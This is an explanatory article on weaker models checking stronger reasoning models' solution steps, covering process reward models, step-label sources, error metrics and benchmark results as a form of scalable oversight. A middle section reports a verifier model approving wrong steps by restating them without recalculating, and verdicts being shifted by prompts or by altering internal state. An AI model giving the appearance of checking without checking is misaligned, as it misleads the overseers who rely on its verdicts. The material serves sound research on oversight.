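# Weaker models as step verifiers for stronger reasoning models

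## What does it mean for a weaker model to check a stronger model's steps?

A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. The working can contain mistakes, and on hard problems people often can't find them quickly. A proof, for example, has no final number to compare with a known answer, and a mathematician may need hours to read it. Another model can instead read the solution and judge it step by step. The model that writes the solutions is the policy (some papers call it the generator, the solver or the prover). The model that judges them is the verifier, which does not see a reference answer.

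The verifier is often weaker than the model whose steps it checks. A weaker verifier is cheaper to run, which matters because it may have to read dozens of solutions to every problem. Also, a developer with the most capable model in existence has nothing stronger to check it with. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) treats step checking as part of scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose abilities approach or exceed those of people.

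Verifiers have three main uses. In best-of-N selection, the policy generates N solutions and the verifier selects the one it scores highest. In guided search, the verifier scores partial solutions and the policy continues only the promising ones. In training, the verifier's judgements serve as the policy's reward.

### A solution with a wrong step

The following problem comes from Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, with an error added here. The denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. What is the numerator? Suppose that a policy writes:

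1. Call the numerator x.
2. The denominator is then 3x − 7.
3. So x/(3x − 7) = 2/5.
4. Cross-multiplying, 5x = 2(3x − 7).
5. So 5x = 6x − 7.
6. Therefore x = 7.

Step 5 is wrong. Twice 7 is 14, so the right-hand side should be 6x − 14, and the numerator is 14. A good verifier accepts steps 1 to 4 and rejects step 5.

Step 6 is harder to classify because it follows correctly from step 5 but is false. ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which experts marked the errors, avoids classifying such steps because the task is to find only the earliest wrong step. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians judge every step of 200 solutions to recent competition problems, and counted a step as wrong if it rests on an earlier mistake. By that rule, the solution above has two wrong steps.

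Papers also differ on how to label steps that are true but insufficiently justified. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution, whereas *LeanPRM* (2026) marks the first step that lacks one. The number of steps also depends partly on how researchers divide the solution. Most split it at blank lines, but the models that write the solutions use blank lines so unevenly that Zheng and colleagues had a language model re-divide every solution before the experts saw it.

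Checking the final answer alone would have been enough to reject this solution, but solutions with a correct final answer often contain a wrong step. In ProcessBench, the experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of such solutions to grade-school problems and in 51.8% of those to the hardest olympiad problems.

### Scores and written checks

A process reward model (PRM) is a verifier trained to score each step. Lightman and colleagues' PRM reads the whole solution in one pass and, at the end of each step, outputs a probability that the step is correct. Other developers alter the model itself. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) replaced the layer that produces text with a small one that produces a single number.

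Comparing whole solutions requires combining each solution's step scores. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, which gives the probability that every step is correct if the step scores can be treated as independent. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) takes the lowest score instead. If a PRM gave 0.10 to step 5 above and 0.98 to the other five, the product would be 0.09 and the minimum 0.10, so the choice would hardly matter. It matters more for long solutions. If twenty steps each score 0.98, the product is 0.67, while the minimum is still 0.98.

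A generative verifier writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained models to write a check of a whole solution and then answer "Yes" or "No" to whether it is correct. The score is the probability of "Yes", averaged over 32 separately sampled checks. In one example, similar to the slip in step 5, a solution simplified −1 + 3(x − 8)/2 to 3x/2 − 23/2, where the constant should be −13. A scoring verifier gave the solution 0.827. The generative verifier redid the simplification, got −13 and gave the solution 0.438, which is correctly below one half, but only slightly.

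A verifier sometimes writes out a check without actually checking the step. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines cases where Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, passed wrong steps. In one, a solution simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44, when the result is x + 59. The verifier restated the faulty line and approved it without recalculating. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the model is often already inclined to accept or reject a step before it writes the relevant paragraph. They could shift its verdicts toward acceptance or rejection by altering its internal state just before that paragraph.

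The practical difference between the two designs is how much computation they can use. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) points out that a scoring PRM uses a fixed amount on a given solution, while a generative verifier can use more by writing more. But when the researchers prompted reasoning models to verify steps without training them for it, some of the checks repeated themselves until they reached the length limit, and others ended up solving the problem from scratch.

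### Where step labels come from

Training a PRM requires many steps labeled as correct or incorrect. Developers get these labels mainly from people, sampled continuations, or another model acting as a judge.

Human labels are the obvious standard for whether a step is correct. Lightman and colleagues collected about 800,000 of them across 75,000 solutions, marking each step positive, negative or neutral, and stopped labelling a solution at its first mistake. Neutral steps were misleading, or valid but unhelpful. Labelling is slow. Hard2Verify took over 500 hours to label 1,860 steps, or at least sixteen minutes a step. The labels are also uncertain. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three experts agreed on the location of the first error. They used up to five experts per solution and still discarded about 30% of the solutions, even though the experts had reference solutions to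 consult.

Wang and colleagues (2023) used the method of continuations, which requires problems with known answers but no human labeller. A model (the "completer") takes the solution up to a given step and finishes it several times (eight in their experiments). The step's "soft" label is the fraction of continuations that reach the known answer. Its "hard" label is 1 if at least one continuation reaches that answer and 0 otherwise.

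This measures the chance of reaching the right answer from a given step, not whether the step itself is correct. In the step 5 example, most continuations from 5x = 6x − 7 will arrive at x = 7, and the step rightly gets a low label. But if one continuation in eight goes back to the original equation and reaches the correct answer, 14, the hard label for this false step becomes 1. The opposite error occurs on difficult problems, where a completer may fail eight times out of eight from a correct step. A weak completer's labels therefore partly reflect its own limits. Using a stronger completer does not obviously solve the problem. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) reports that continuation labels deviate substantially from human ones regardless of the completer's capability and the number of samples.

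Developers who use a judging model ask a capable model which steps are wrong. In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026), GPT-4.1 names the first incorrect step. Every step before it counts as correct, and training excludes every step after it. The judge is itself a verifier and makes errors, but repeating the check can reduce them. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-32B check each solution 16 times without the reference answer and took a majority vote on each step. On 788 steps that they labelled themselves, the vote matched their labels 89% of the time, compared with 76% for a single check.

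In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models*, Zhang and colleagues compared the three sources of step labels by training a PRM on each and testing it on ProcessBench. The PRM trained on human labels had a balanced F1 (defined below) of 56.5 out of 100, compared with 46.5 for labels from a judging model and 40.1 for labels from continuations. It was trained on only 264,000 examples, while the other two had 860,000 each. But the human labels were for a different set of solutions, so only the results for the judging model and continuations can be compared directly.

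Formal proof is a newer source of step labels. *LeanPRM* translates each step into Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and labels the step by whether the translation passes. Translation errors can make these labels wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a sound step fails because the Lean version cites a library lemma in a form the library does not accept.

### Measuring a verifier

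A verifier can reject a correct step or accept a wrong one, so it takes two numbers to describe its mistakes. The acceptance rate is the share of correct steps it accepts; the remainder is the false rejection rate. The catch rate is the share of wrong steps it rejects; the remainder is the false acceptance rate. Both rates can also be measured on whole solutions.

Papers usually call these the true positive rate and the true negative rate, but which is which depends on whether the researchers count a correct step or an error as the "positive". Hard2Verify counts a correct step as positive, so a false positive is an error the verifier missed. *BioPRM* (2026), a verifier for laboratory protocols, counts an error as positive, so a false positive is a correct step that the verifier flagged as wrong.

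Plain accuracy is a poor summary of the two rates because it depends on the mix of steps. In Hard2Verify 58% of the steps are correct, so a verifier that accepts everything is right 58% of the time. Two other summaries give correct and wrong steps equal weight. With A for the acceptance rate and C for the catch rate:

- balanced accuracy = (A + C) / 2
- balanced F1 = 2AC / (A + C)

Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of A and C, so it is low whenever either rate is low. (ProcessBench and many later papers call it just "F1", which elsewhere means a combination of precision and recall.) A verifier that accepts everything has A = 100% and C = 0. Its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as a coin toss, but its balanced F1 is 0, compared with 50% for the coin toss.

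Real verifiers can come close to this extreme. Pandit and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, to find the first error in each Hard2Verify solution. Its balanced accuracy was 49.44% and its balanced F1 was 2.50%. Solving the two equations gives an acceptance rate of about 98% and a catch rate of about 1%.

Balanced accuracy and balanced F1 can also move in opposite directions. In their work on strictness, Zhou and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on the same task with a standard prompt and then with one that told it to be more critical. The acceptance rate fell from 94.0% to 78.6% and the catch rate rose from 12.8% to 18.0%. As a result, balanced accuracy fell from 53.4% to 48.3%, while balanced F1 rose from 22.4% to 29.1%. Whether the second prompt made the model a better verifier depends on how much worse a missed error is than a false alarm, which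 neither measure can determine.

### From steps to solutions

Error rates that look tolerable for a single step add up over a solution. For example, a verifier might accept 95% of correct steps and catch 60% of wrong ones, with errors that are independent from step to step. It passes a solution only if it accepts every step.

Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of correct steps and catches 60% of wrong ones, its judgments are independent, and a solution passes only if the verifier accepts every step. A correct ten-step solution then passes with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A solution with nine correct steps and one wrong one passes with probability 0.95⁹ × 0.40, or about 25%. The verifier therefore rejects about 75% of these flawed solutions, although it catches only 60% of wrong steps. The rate is higher for solutions because in about 15 of every 100 flawed solutions, the verifier misses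 the real error but rejects a correct step.

Benchmarks that ask for the first error give no credit for such luck. If the wrong step is the fifth, the verifier has to accept the four before it and reject that one, which it manages 0.95⁴ × 0.60, or 49%, of the time. So one and the same verifier can appear in print with quite different figures:

| What is judged | Acceptance rate | Catch rate | Balanced accuracy | Balanced F1 |
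|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps | 95.0% | 60.0% | 77.5% | 73.5% |
| Ten-step solutions, at most one wrong step | 59.9% | 74.8% | 67.3% | 66.5% |
| First error, at step 5 of 10 | 59.9% | 48.9% | 54.4% | 53.8% |

Treating the verifier's errors on different steps as independent is a simplification, because a verifier that has misread the problem will probably misjudge several steps. If its false rejections all fell on the same few solutions, nearly 95% of correct solutions would pass instead of 60%.

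Users ultimately want to know how much better the accepted solutions are than the policy's output as a whole. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measure this in *Variation in Verification* as the verifier gain, which is the accuracy of the solutions the verifier accepts minus the policy's accuracy without it. If a policy is right half the time and otherwise makes one wrong step, the verifier above raises accuracy from 50% to about 70%, a gain of 20 points. If the policy is right 90% of the time, the same verifier with the same error rates adds less than 6 points.

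### Three senses of "weaker"

A verifier can be weaker than a policy because it has fewer parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), solves fewer problems, or uses less computation on each judgement. People often treat these meanings as interchangeable, but a verifier can be weaker in one sense without being weaker in the others.

Parameter count is the easiest measure of a model's strength to look up, but probably the least informative. Training also matters, and recent small models often solve more problems than older large ones. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Rahman and colleagues list Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct at 83.6% and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct at 68.0%, although the Llama model has ten times as many parameters.

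Solving ability is how often a model reaches the right answer when it attempts a problem on its own. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou and colleagues estimated it by sampling 64 attempts at each problem from each verifier. It depends on the set of problems, so a verifier may be weaker than the model it checks in geometry but stronger in algebra. A PRM that no longer has its text layer cannot attempt problems, so one can only test the model from which its developers made it.

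Step-proving ability, or how often a model can justify a step it is given, is a narrower measure that may be closer to what a step verifier needs. A model might fail to set up the equation in step 3 but still be able to confirm that step 4 follows from it.

The computation needed for each judgement depends on the model's size and how much it writes. In the strictness study, Zhou and colleagues estimate it as twice the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) processed. By that estimate, Qwen3-8B, allowed to reason at length, and the much larger Llama-3.3-70B each used about 70 trillion operations per Hard2Verify solution, because Qwen processed some 4,500 tokens and Llama some 500. Qwen was the better verifier, with a balanced F1 of 22.4% or 29.1%, depending on the prompt, compared with 8.4% for Llama.

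More computation does not guarantee a better verifier either. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, which uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, scored 31.4% in the same comparison with 5 trillion operations. The effect of computation is easier to see within one family of models. Pandit and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20B and the larger gpt-oss-120B at different settings for how long the model reasons. On single steps, the small model reached a balanced F1 of 70.9% at its highest setting, while the large one reached 61.5% at its lowest. With both at the highest setting, the large model scored higher, at 74.6%.

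## Why might checking a step be easier than producing it?

Some problems have solutions that are hard to find but easy to check. For example, 8,051 is the product of two primes. Finding them by hand means trying one possible divisor after another, but anyone who has the answer, 83 and 97, can confirm it with one multiplication. The difference in effort grows with the size of the number. A computer multiplies two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but no published method can recover them from their product in a practical amount of time on existing computers.

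Hamiltonian cycles are another standard example. A graph is a set of points (vertices) with lines (edges) between some of them, and a Hamiltonian cycle is a round trip along the edges that visits every vertex exactly once. Checking a proposed trip through 20 vertices means confirming that it includes each vertex once and that the graph contains all 20 edges. But 20 vertices allow about 60 quadrillion different round trips, and no method can always find a valid one quickly unless P = NP. This would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, which most computer scientists doubt.

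The two primes and the cycle are certificates. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) define a certificate as "a short, efficiently checkable object that witnesses some claim". If the steps of a written solution work like certificates, a verifier needs much less ability to check them than the policy needed to write them.

### A checker that cannot find proofs

The proof checker Lean is the limiting case of a weak verifier. A person, a search program or an AI model can find the proof by any method. Lean then translates it into a fully explicit form in which every inference follows one of a few fixed rules, and a program called the kernel checks the result. *What is the kernel?* explains that nobody therefore has to trust the more complicated software that helped produce the proof. The kernel is small compared with that software, though a contributor to the Lean Zulip Chat Archive (2025), a forum for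 Lean users, estimated it at about 20,000 lines of code. It does not search for proofs, so it cannot solve problems itself, but barring bugs it catches every invalid proof.

In December 2026 Lean's kernel checked a major research result, a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture held that any smooth space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. An internal OpenAI model constructed a counterexample, and Lean accepted the proof, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026). The check covers one central theorem but not the further claims in OpenAI's six papers, such as that infinitely many counterexamples exist. People also have to confirm that the Lean statement means what mathematicians mean by the conjecture.

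The papers include a second proof by a different route, which had no Lean version when they came out. Kim Morrison, a mathematician who helped develop the methods it uses, wrote half in jest that without a Lean proof "maybe it is nonsense", and invited others to help write one (*The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, 2026). So a program with no mathematical ability can confirm the first proof, but the second still needs expert readers.

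### A model that verifies without generating

The kernel is a program that people wrote, but the verifiers discussed here are language models that have to learn how to check steps. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that a language model can tell correct answers from wrong ones even when it is almost unable to generate a correct one, though their result covers whole answers rather than individual steps.

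They studied implicit reward models, which score an answer by how much more probable it is under one language model than under another. The first model, π, is the one in training. The second, π_ref, is a fixed reference, usually the model from which training started. For a problem x and an answer y, the score is

r(x, y) = β ln [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

where β is a positive constant. Raising the score of a correct answer therefore means making the model more likely to write it. Some researchers had suspected that these models often judge worse than verifiers with a separate scoring layer because they have to learn to generate correct answers as well as to recognize them.

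Razin and colleagues prove that a model can verify answers accurately without being good at generating them. They score an answer by β ln(p/p_ref), where p is its probability under the model and p_ref its probability under a reference model. A model is a verifier with margin δ if it scores every correct answer at least δ higher than every wrong one. To build one, they multiply the reference model's probability for each correct answer by e^(δ/β), then divide all the probabilities by their sum, Z. Correct answers now score δ − β ln Z and wrong ones −β ln Z, so the margin is exactly δ. Because Z is greater than 1, the chance of generating a correct answer grows by less than a factor of e^(δ/β).

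For example, suppose the reference model answers a problem correctly once in a trillion attempts, with β = 0.01 and δ = 0.07. The factor is e^7, or about 1,100. The new model ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, but it still answers correctly only about once in a billion attempts.

This proves that such a model exists. The construction uses the full set of correct answers to decide which probabilities to raise, so it assumes the knowledge that a verifier needs. It shows that a model can verify answers without being able to generate them, but not that verifying is easy or that training will produce such a model.

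Razin and colleagues also trained Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion parameters, as an implicit reward model. They generated random graphs with 10 vertices, each with at least one Hamiltonian cycle, and paired a correct cycle for each graph with an ordering of the vertices that was not a cycle. After training on 1,000 of these pairs, the implicit reward model scored the correct cycle higher in 99.3% of 200 new pairs, compared with 98.0% for a version with a separate scoring layer. The implicit model failed to generate a correct cycle for any of the 1,200 graphs.

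With a single attempt per graph, a success rate of a fraction of a percent would look the same as a complete inability. The preference test may also have been easy. These graphs have about 17 edges on average, so a random ordering of the vertices would lack about six of the ten edges it needs. If the wrong orderings were random, a rough count of missing edges would have been enough to reject them.

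### How step checking helps a weak policy

Checking each step has a further advantage over checking whole solutions, which *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) analyzes mathematically. The paper calls a policy "α-good" on a problem if, after any correct partial solution it writes, its next step is correct with probability at least α. If α is 0.5, the probability that a 20-step solution is entirely correct may be as low as 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. A verifier that read only finished solutions would then have to check about a million of them to find a correct one.

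Now suppose a perfect verifier checks each step as soon as the policy writes it, and the policy gets up to ten tries per step. It gets stuck on a step only if all ten tries are wrong, which happens with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. The chance of getting stuck anywhere in 20 steps is 1 − (1 − 0.5¹⁰)²⁰, or about 2%. On average the policy needs two tries per step, so it writes about 40 steps instead of millions. For longer solutions, the limit on tries per step only has to grow with the logarithm of the solution's length. The result also holds for a group of policies, as long as at least one of them is α-good at each step.

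A false rejection usually requires only one more try, but a false acceptance ruins the solution because every later step builds on the mistake. The verifier from the earlier example accepts 95% of correct steps and catches 60% of wrong ones. Under the policy above, only about 70% of the steps it accepts are correct, so a finished 20-step solution is correct about once in 1,100 times. That is far better than once in a million, but useless in practice. If the verifier catches 99% of wrong steps instead, about 81% of finished solutions are correct.

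Balcan and colleagues prove a guarantee for verifiers that have to learn, but it rests on strong assumptions:

- The set of possible verifiers from which training selects contains a perfect one, which agrees with an expert about every step.
- The problem and the preceding steps are enough to determine whether a step is correct.
- The policy is α-good on some share γ of problems, for a value of α that is known in advance, and new problems come from the same distribution as the training problems.
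- During training, the expert labels steps that the policy writes in response to the learning verifier's own verdicts. A complete list of the correct solutions to each training problem can replace the expert if that list is short.

The expert's standard also has to require progress toward a solution. Otherwise the policy could write a series of true but useless steps, and the verifier would be right to accept each one.

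Under these assumptions, the combined system either outputs a solution or answers "I don't know". With high probability, training produces a system that outputs a wrong solution on at most a share ε_s of problems. A smaller ε_s requires more training problems. If the learning method never accepts a wrong step, ε_s is zero, but learning can be very slow. With 1,000 candidate verifiers, a method that may both accept wrong steps and reject correct ones makes at most about ten mistakes before it identifies a perfect verifier, while a method that may never accept a wrong step can make 999.

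The fourth assumption matters because a false rejection can change what the policy writes next. A verifier trained only on records of a perfect verifier has no examples of what happens after a false rejection. Balcan and colleagues construct a case in which such a verifier then accepts wrong steps much more often than one trained on the consequences of its own verdicts.

None of this requires the verifier to be as large as the policy or able to solve the problems itself. However, the first assumption leaves open whether a weaker model can judge a stronger model's steps almost perfectly.

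### Steps without certificates

The certificate argument is weaker for ordinary written mathematics. A Hamiltonian cycle gives the checker everything it needs, but an informal step usually leaves out some of the reasons for its conclusion. For example, a solution might read "the series converges uniformly, so we can integrate it term by term". A textbook theorem justifies the integration if the series converges uniformly, but a verifier may have to prove that this particular series does to know whether the claim is true.

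How hard a step is to check depends on how much the writer left out. At one extreme is a complete Lean proof, where every inference is so small that a simple program can check it. At the other is a "proof" whose only step is the theorem itself, so checking that step is as hard as proving the theorem.

Proofs in research mathematics can leave out many details. Grigori Perelman's proof of the original, three-dimensional Poincaré conjecture took up fewer than 70 pages. FrenzyMath's *Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) recounts that John Morgan and Gang Tian wrote a book of more than 500 pages to fill in the details. FrenzyMath's mathematicians and AI agents then expanded the argument again into a Lean proof, the first version that a simple program could check.

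### Four competences

"Checking is easier than producing" runs together several different abilities. Take the problem of showing that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n. A solution might begin by rewriting n³ − n as (n − 1)n(n + 1), a product of three consecutive numbers, one of which must be divisible by 3 and at least one by 2. A model could have any of these abilities without the others:

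- **Solving the problem** means finding and completing a whole proof.
- **Thinking of the step** means having the idea of factoring n³ − n.
- **Proving the step once stated** means confirming the factorization, which only requires multiplying out the brackets.
- **Spotting a flaw** means noticing when a step is false. If the solution had n³ − n = (n − 1)²(n + 1) instead, trying n = 2 would be enough, since the left side is 6 and the right side is 3.

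A verifier needs to be able to prove correct steps and find counterexamples to wrong ones. A proof gives it good reason to accept a step, and a counterexample gives it good reason to reject one. When it finds neither, it has to guess, because failing to prove a step does not show that the step is wrong, and failing to find a flaw does not show that it is right. If the verifier tends to accept such steps, it will catch fewer of the wrong ones, and if it tends to reject them, it will accept fewer of the correct ones.

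### Proving a step and proving a theorem

*ProofGap* (Xie, Hui and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models prove a stated step with how well they solve the whole problem. The researchers took 3,015 exercises with solutions from a textbook of mathematical analysis (roughly, rigorous calculus), divided the solutions into 26,116 steps, and translated the steps into Lean. For each step, a model received the available assumptions, including the results of earlier steps, and had to write a Lean proof. In a separate test, it had to prove the whole exercise from the original assumptions. Models had eight attempts at each task, each of at most 8,192 tokens, and Lean checked the proofs.

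Eight models attempted a sample of 280 steps and the 280 exercises those steps came from. The last three models in the table are small and specialize in Lean proofs.

| Model | Single steps proved | Whole exercises proved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 87.9% | 21.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.9% | 13.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 81.1% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.0% | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 39.6% | 5.7% |
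| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 39.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B | 35.7% | 4.3% |

Every model proved far more steps than exercises, and one ability is a poor guide to the other. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 4.8 proved equally many steps, but GPT-5.6-sol proved half as many exercises again. GLM-5.2 proved slightly fewer exercises than any of the small specialists, but many more steps. (The differences in exercises at the bottom of the table come to only a handful out of 280.)

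The full set of exercises includes problems that the small specialists failed to solve. In those exercises, they proved on average between 26% and 29% of the steps. They can therefore prove some steps of problems they can't solve, though they left most of the steps unproved.

The size of the step makes a large difference. When the reference proof of a step was one or two lines long, all five general-purpose models proved at least 97% of the steps. When it was 16 lines or longer, Claude Opus 4.8 proved 66% and GLM-5.2 only 11%. A long step is closer to a small theorem, so having someone else state it helps less.

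One could build a very strict verifier from such a model by accepting a step only if the model proves it in Lean. Its catch rate would be close to 100% if the translation into Lean were accurate. Its acceptance rate on steps like these would be the figure in the middle column of the table, so even the best models would reject about one correct step in eight, and the small specialists would reject most correct steps.

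The comparison probably exaggerates the difference between the two abilities. An exercise has about nine steps on average, so proving its steps separately allows about 70 attempts, compared with eight for the whole exercise. The token limit is also the same for one step as for a complete proof, which leaves less room for the longer task. Both tests require Lean proofs, so a model may fail even if it could explain in words why a statement is true.

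ProofGap also leaves out two of the four competences. The textbook supplies the steps, so the models never have to think of them, and every step is true, so the benchmark does not measure whether a model can spot a flaw. A model may be better or worse at spotting flaws than at proving steps. It may refute a false identity by substituting one number when it could not have proved the correct version, but it may also miss an error it could have found. For example, Qwen3-8B accepted x + 44 as the simplified form of (x − 16 + 100) − 25, although a line of arithmetic would have exposed the mistake.

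## How does accuracy change with the size of the verifier?

To measure how often verifiers catch wrong steps, researchers need real solutions in which people have marked the mistakes. They can then run verifiers of different sizes on the same solutions and compare the scores.

### Size ladders on ProcessBench

The problems in ProcessBench come from four older test sets: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (competition problems), and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (mostly olympiad problems). GSM8K accounts for 400 of the 3,400 solutions and each of the other sets for 1,000. Zheng and colleagues generated the solutions with twelve Qwen and Llama models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

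The verifier's task here is to find the first wrong step in a solution. Its acceptance rate is therefore the share of fully correct solutions it passes, and its catch rate is the share of flawed solutions in which it identifies the first wrong step.

Zheng and colleagues gave this task to general-purpose models from several families, without training them for it, and took a majority vote over eight answers from each model. The table gives the balanced F1, averaged over the four test sets.

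| Family | 7B or 8B | 14B | 32B | 70B or 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 32.6 | 52.2 | 49.3 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 6.7 | 37.8 | 56.1 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 19.9 | – | – | 45.5 |
| Qwen2 | 13.6 | – | – | 49.8 |
| Llama 3.1 | 5.1 | – | – | 52.7 |
| Llama 3 | 11.1 | – | – | 29.1 |

In every family the largest model beat the smallest, by 18 to 49 points. The only larger model to score below the next smaller one was Qwen2.5 32B, which had a lower balanced F1 than the 14B model. On average the 32B model accepted 96% of correct solutions and caught 34% of errors, compared with 84% and 38% for the 14B model. Its low catch rate reduces its balanced F1, but its balanced accuracy is higher, at 64.7% compared with 61.3% for the 14B model.

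The smallest models failed in opposite ways. On OlympiadBench, Llama-3.1-8B passed 1.5% of the correct solutions because it marked a step as wrong in nearly all of them. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B passed 99.1% of the correct solutions but located 2.1% of the errors. Both had a balanced F1 below 5, so a low score doesn't show whether a verifier is too strict or too lenient.

Scores were lower on harder problems at every size. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 76.2 on GSM8K to 52.2 on Omni-MATH, and the 14B model fell from 69.3 to 41.3. *AceMath* (2024) suggests that difficulty also limits how much a small verifier gains from training. It trained reward models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5 family to score whole solutions. With more training data, models of every size improved on GSM8K. On harder sets, including college-level material, the 14B and 32B models also improved, but the 0.5B and 1.5B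 models barely did.

Zhou and colleagues tested newer models on ProcessBench in their 2026 work on strictness. With its extended reasoning switched off, Qwen3-1.7B had a balanced F1 of 20.9 with the standard prompt. Qwen3-8B had 65.9, or 69.9 with a prompt that told it to be more critical, and Qwen3-14B had 71.6. Nearly all of the gain came from locating more errors. With the standard prompt, the 1.7B and 8B models both passed 96.4% of the correct GSM8K solutions, but the 1.7B model located 17.9% of the errors and the 8B model located 54.6%.

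Accuracy rises much less from 8B to 14B than from 1.7B to 8B. In the same comparison, Qwen3-8B also beat two older but much larger models, Qwen2.5-72B (59.7) and Llama-3.3-70B (58.6).

### Harder problems and stronger policies

ProcessBench provides little evidence about how well weak models check strong ones, because weak models wrote many of its solutions. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters wrote slightly more than half of the solutions in its two olympiad sets. Hard2Verify contains only solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which were among the most capable models when Pandit and colleagues built it in 2025. Nearly all the verifiers they tested were weaker than at least one of these three models.

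The 80 problems come from ten competition sets released between July 2024 and July 2025, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam competition. Most ask for a proof or another open-ended answer, so a verifier can't just compare the result with an answer it saw in training. Each policy attempted every problem once, without web search or a code interpreter. Pandit and colleagues discarded unsuitable solutions, such as those with only a few long, dense steps, and kept 200.

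A team of 52 annotators, 35 of them with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, judged the steps with access to the official solutions. Grading one solution took 90 minutes on average, and three rounds of review followed. The annotators marked 1,080 of the 1,860 steps as correct and 780 as wrong. Judging from the published percentages, only 42 of the 200 solutions are correct throughout. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions contain no wrong steps.

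The researchers tested 29 verifiers, of which 23 were general-purpose models prompted to write a check and six were PRMs. Models with adjustable reasoning ran at their highest setting. The verifiers had three tasks: judge every step, judge the whole solution (which passes only if the verifier accepts all its steps), and find the first error as in ProcessBench.

Scores on the first-error task were far lower than on ProcessBench:

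| Verifier | ProcessBench, balanced F1 | Hard2Verify, balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.6 | 16.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 52.2 | 18.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.2 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.0 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.3 |

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model that Zhang and colleagues trained to check reasoning steps, scored less than half as much on Hard2Verify as on ProcessBench. The three general-purpose Qwen2.5 models also no longer ranked by size. The 72B model led the 7B one by almost 29 points on ProcessBench, but they were level on Hard2Verify. (The ProcessBench scores for the general-purpose models use eight votes and the Hard2Verify scores a single answer, but ProcessBench scores rise nearly as steeply with size when the models give single answers.) Extra size helped these models find mistakes in easier solutions, but that advantage disappeared on harder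 ones.

Hard2Verify has harder problems, stronger policies, more proofs and a stricter standard of justification than the other benchmark, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

### Step verdicts by size

The next table shows how well verifiers judged each step in Hard2Verify. The last column gives their balanced F1 on whole solutions. The table includes GPT-5, the best of the 29 verifiers, for comparison.

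| Verifier | Acceptance rate, steps | Catch rate, steps | Balanced F1, steps | Balanced F1, solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 93.0% | 37.6% | 53.5 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 94.2% | 36.8% | 52.9 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.9% | 36.0% | 51.8 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 97.4% | 47.7% | 64.0 | 77.9 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 93.1% | 57.3% | 70.9 | 83.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5% | 61.7% | 74.6 | 83.7 |
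| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 87.1% | 28.0% | 42.4 | 57.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89.5% | 22.1% | 35.5 | 64.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.4% | 10.1% | 18.4 | 28.2 |
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 85.8 | 89.5 |

The Qwen3 models did not improve between 8 and 32 billion parameters. They caught about 293, 287 and 281 of the 780 wrong steps. The 235B model caught about 372, but this gain is hard to attribute to size alone. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, scored 61.9. That is close to the 235B model and ten points above the 32B model, which uses all of its parameters for every token.

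The larger of the two gpt-oss models was slightly more accurate than the smaller one, by less than four points on individual steps and almost nothing on whole solutions. The smaller one beat every Qwen3 model that Pandit and colleagues tested.

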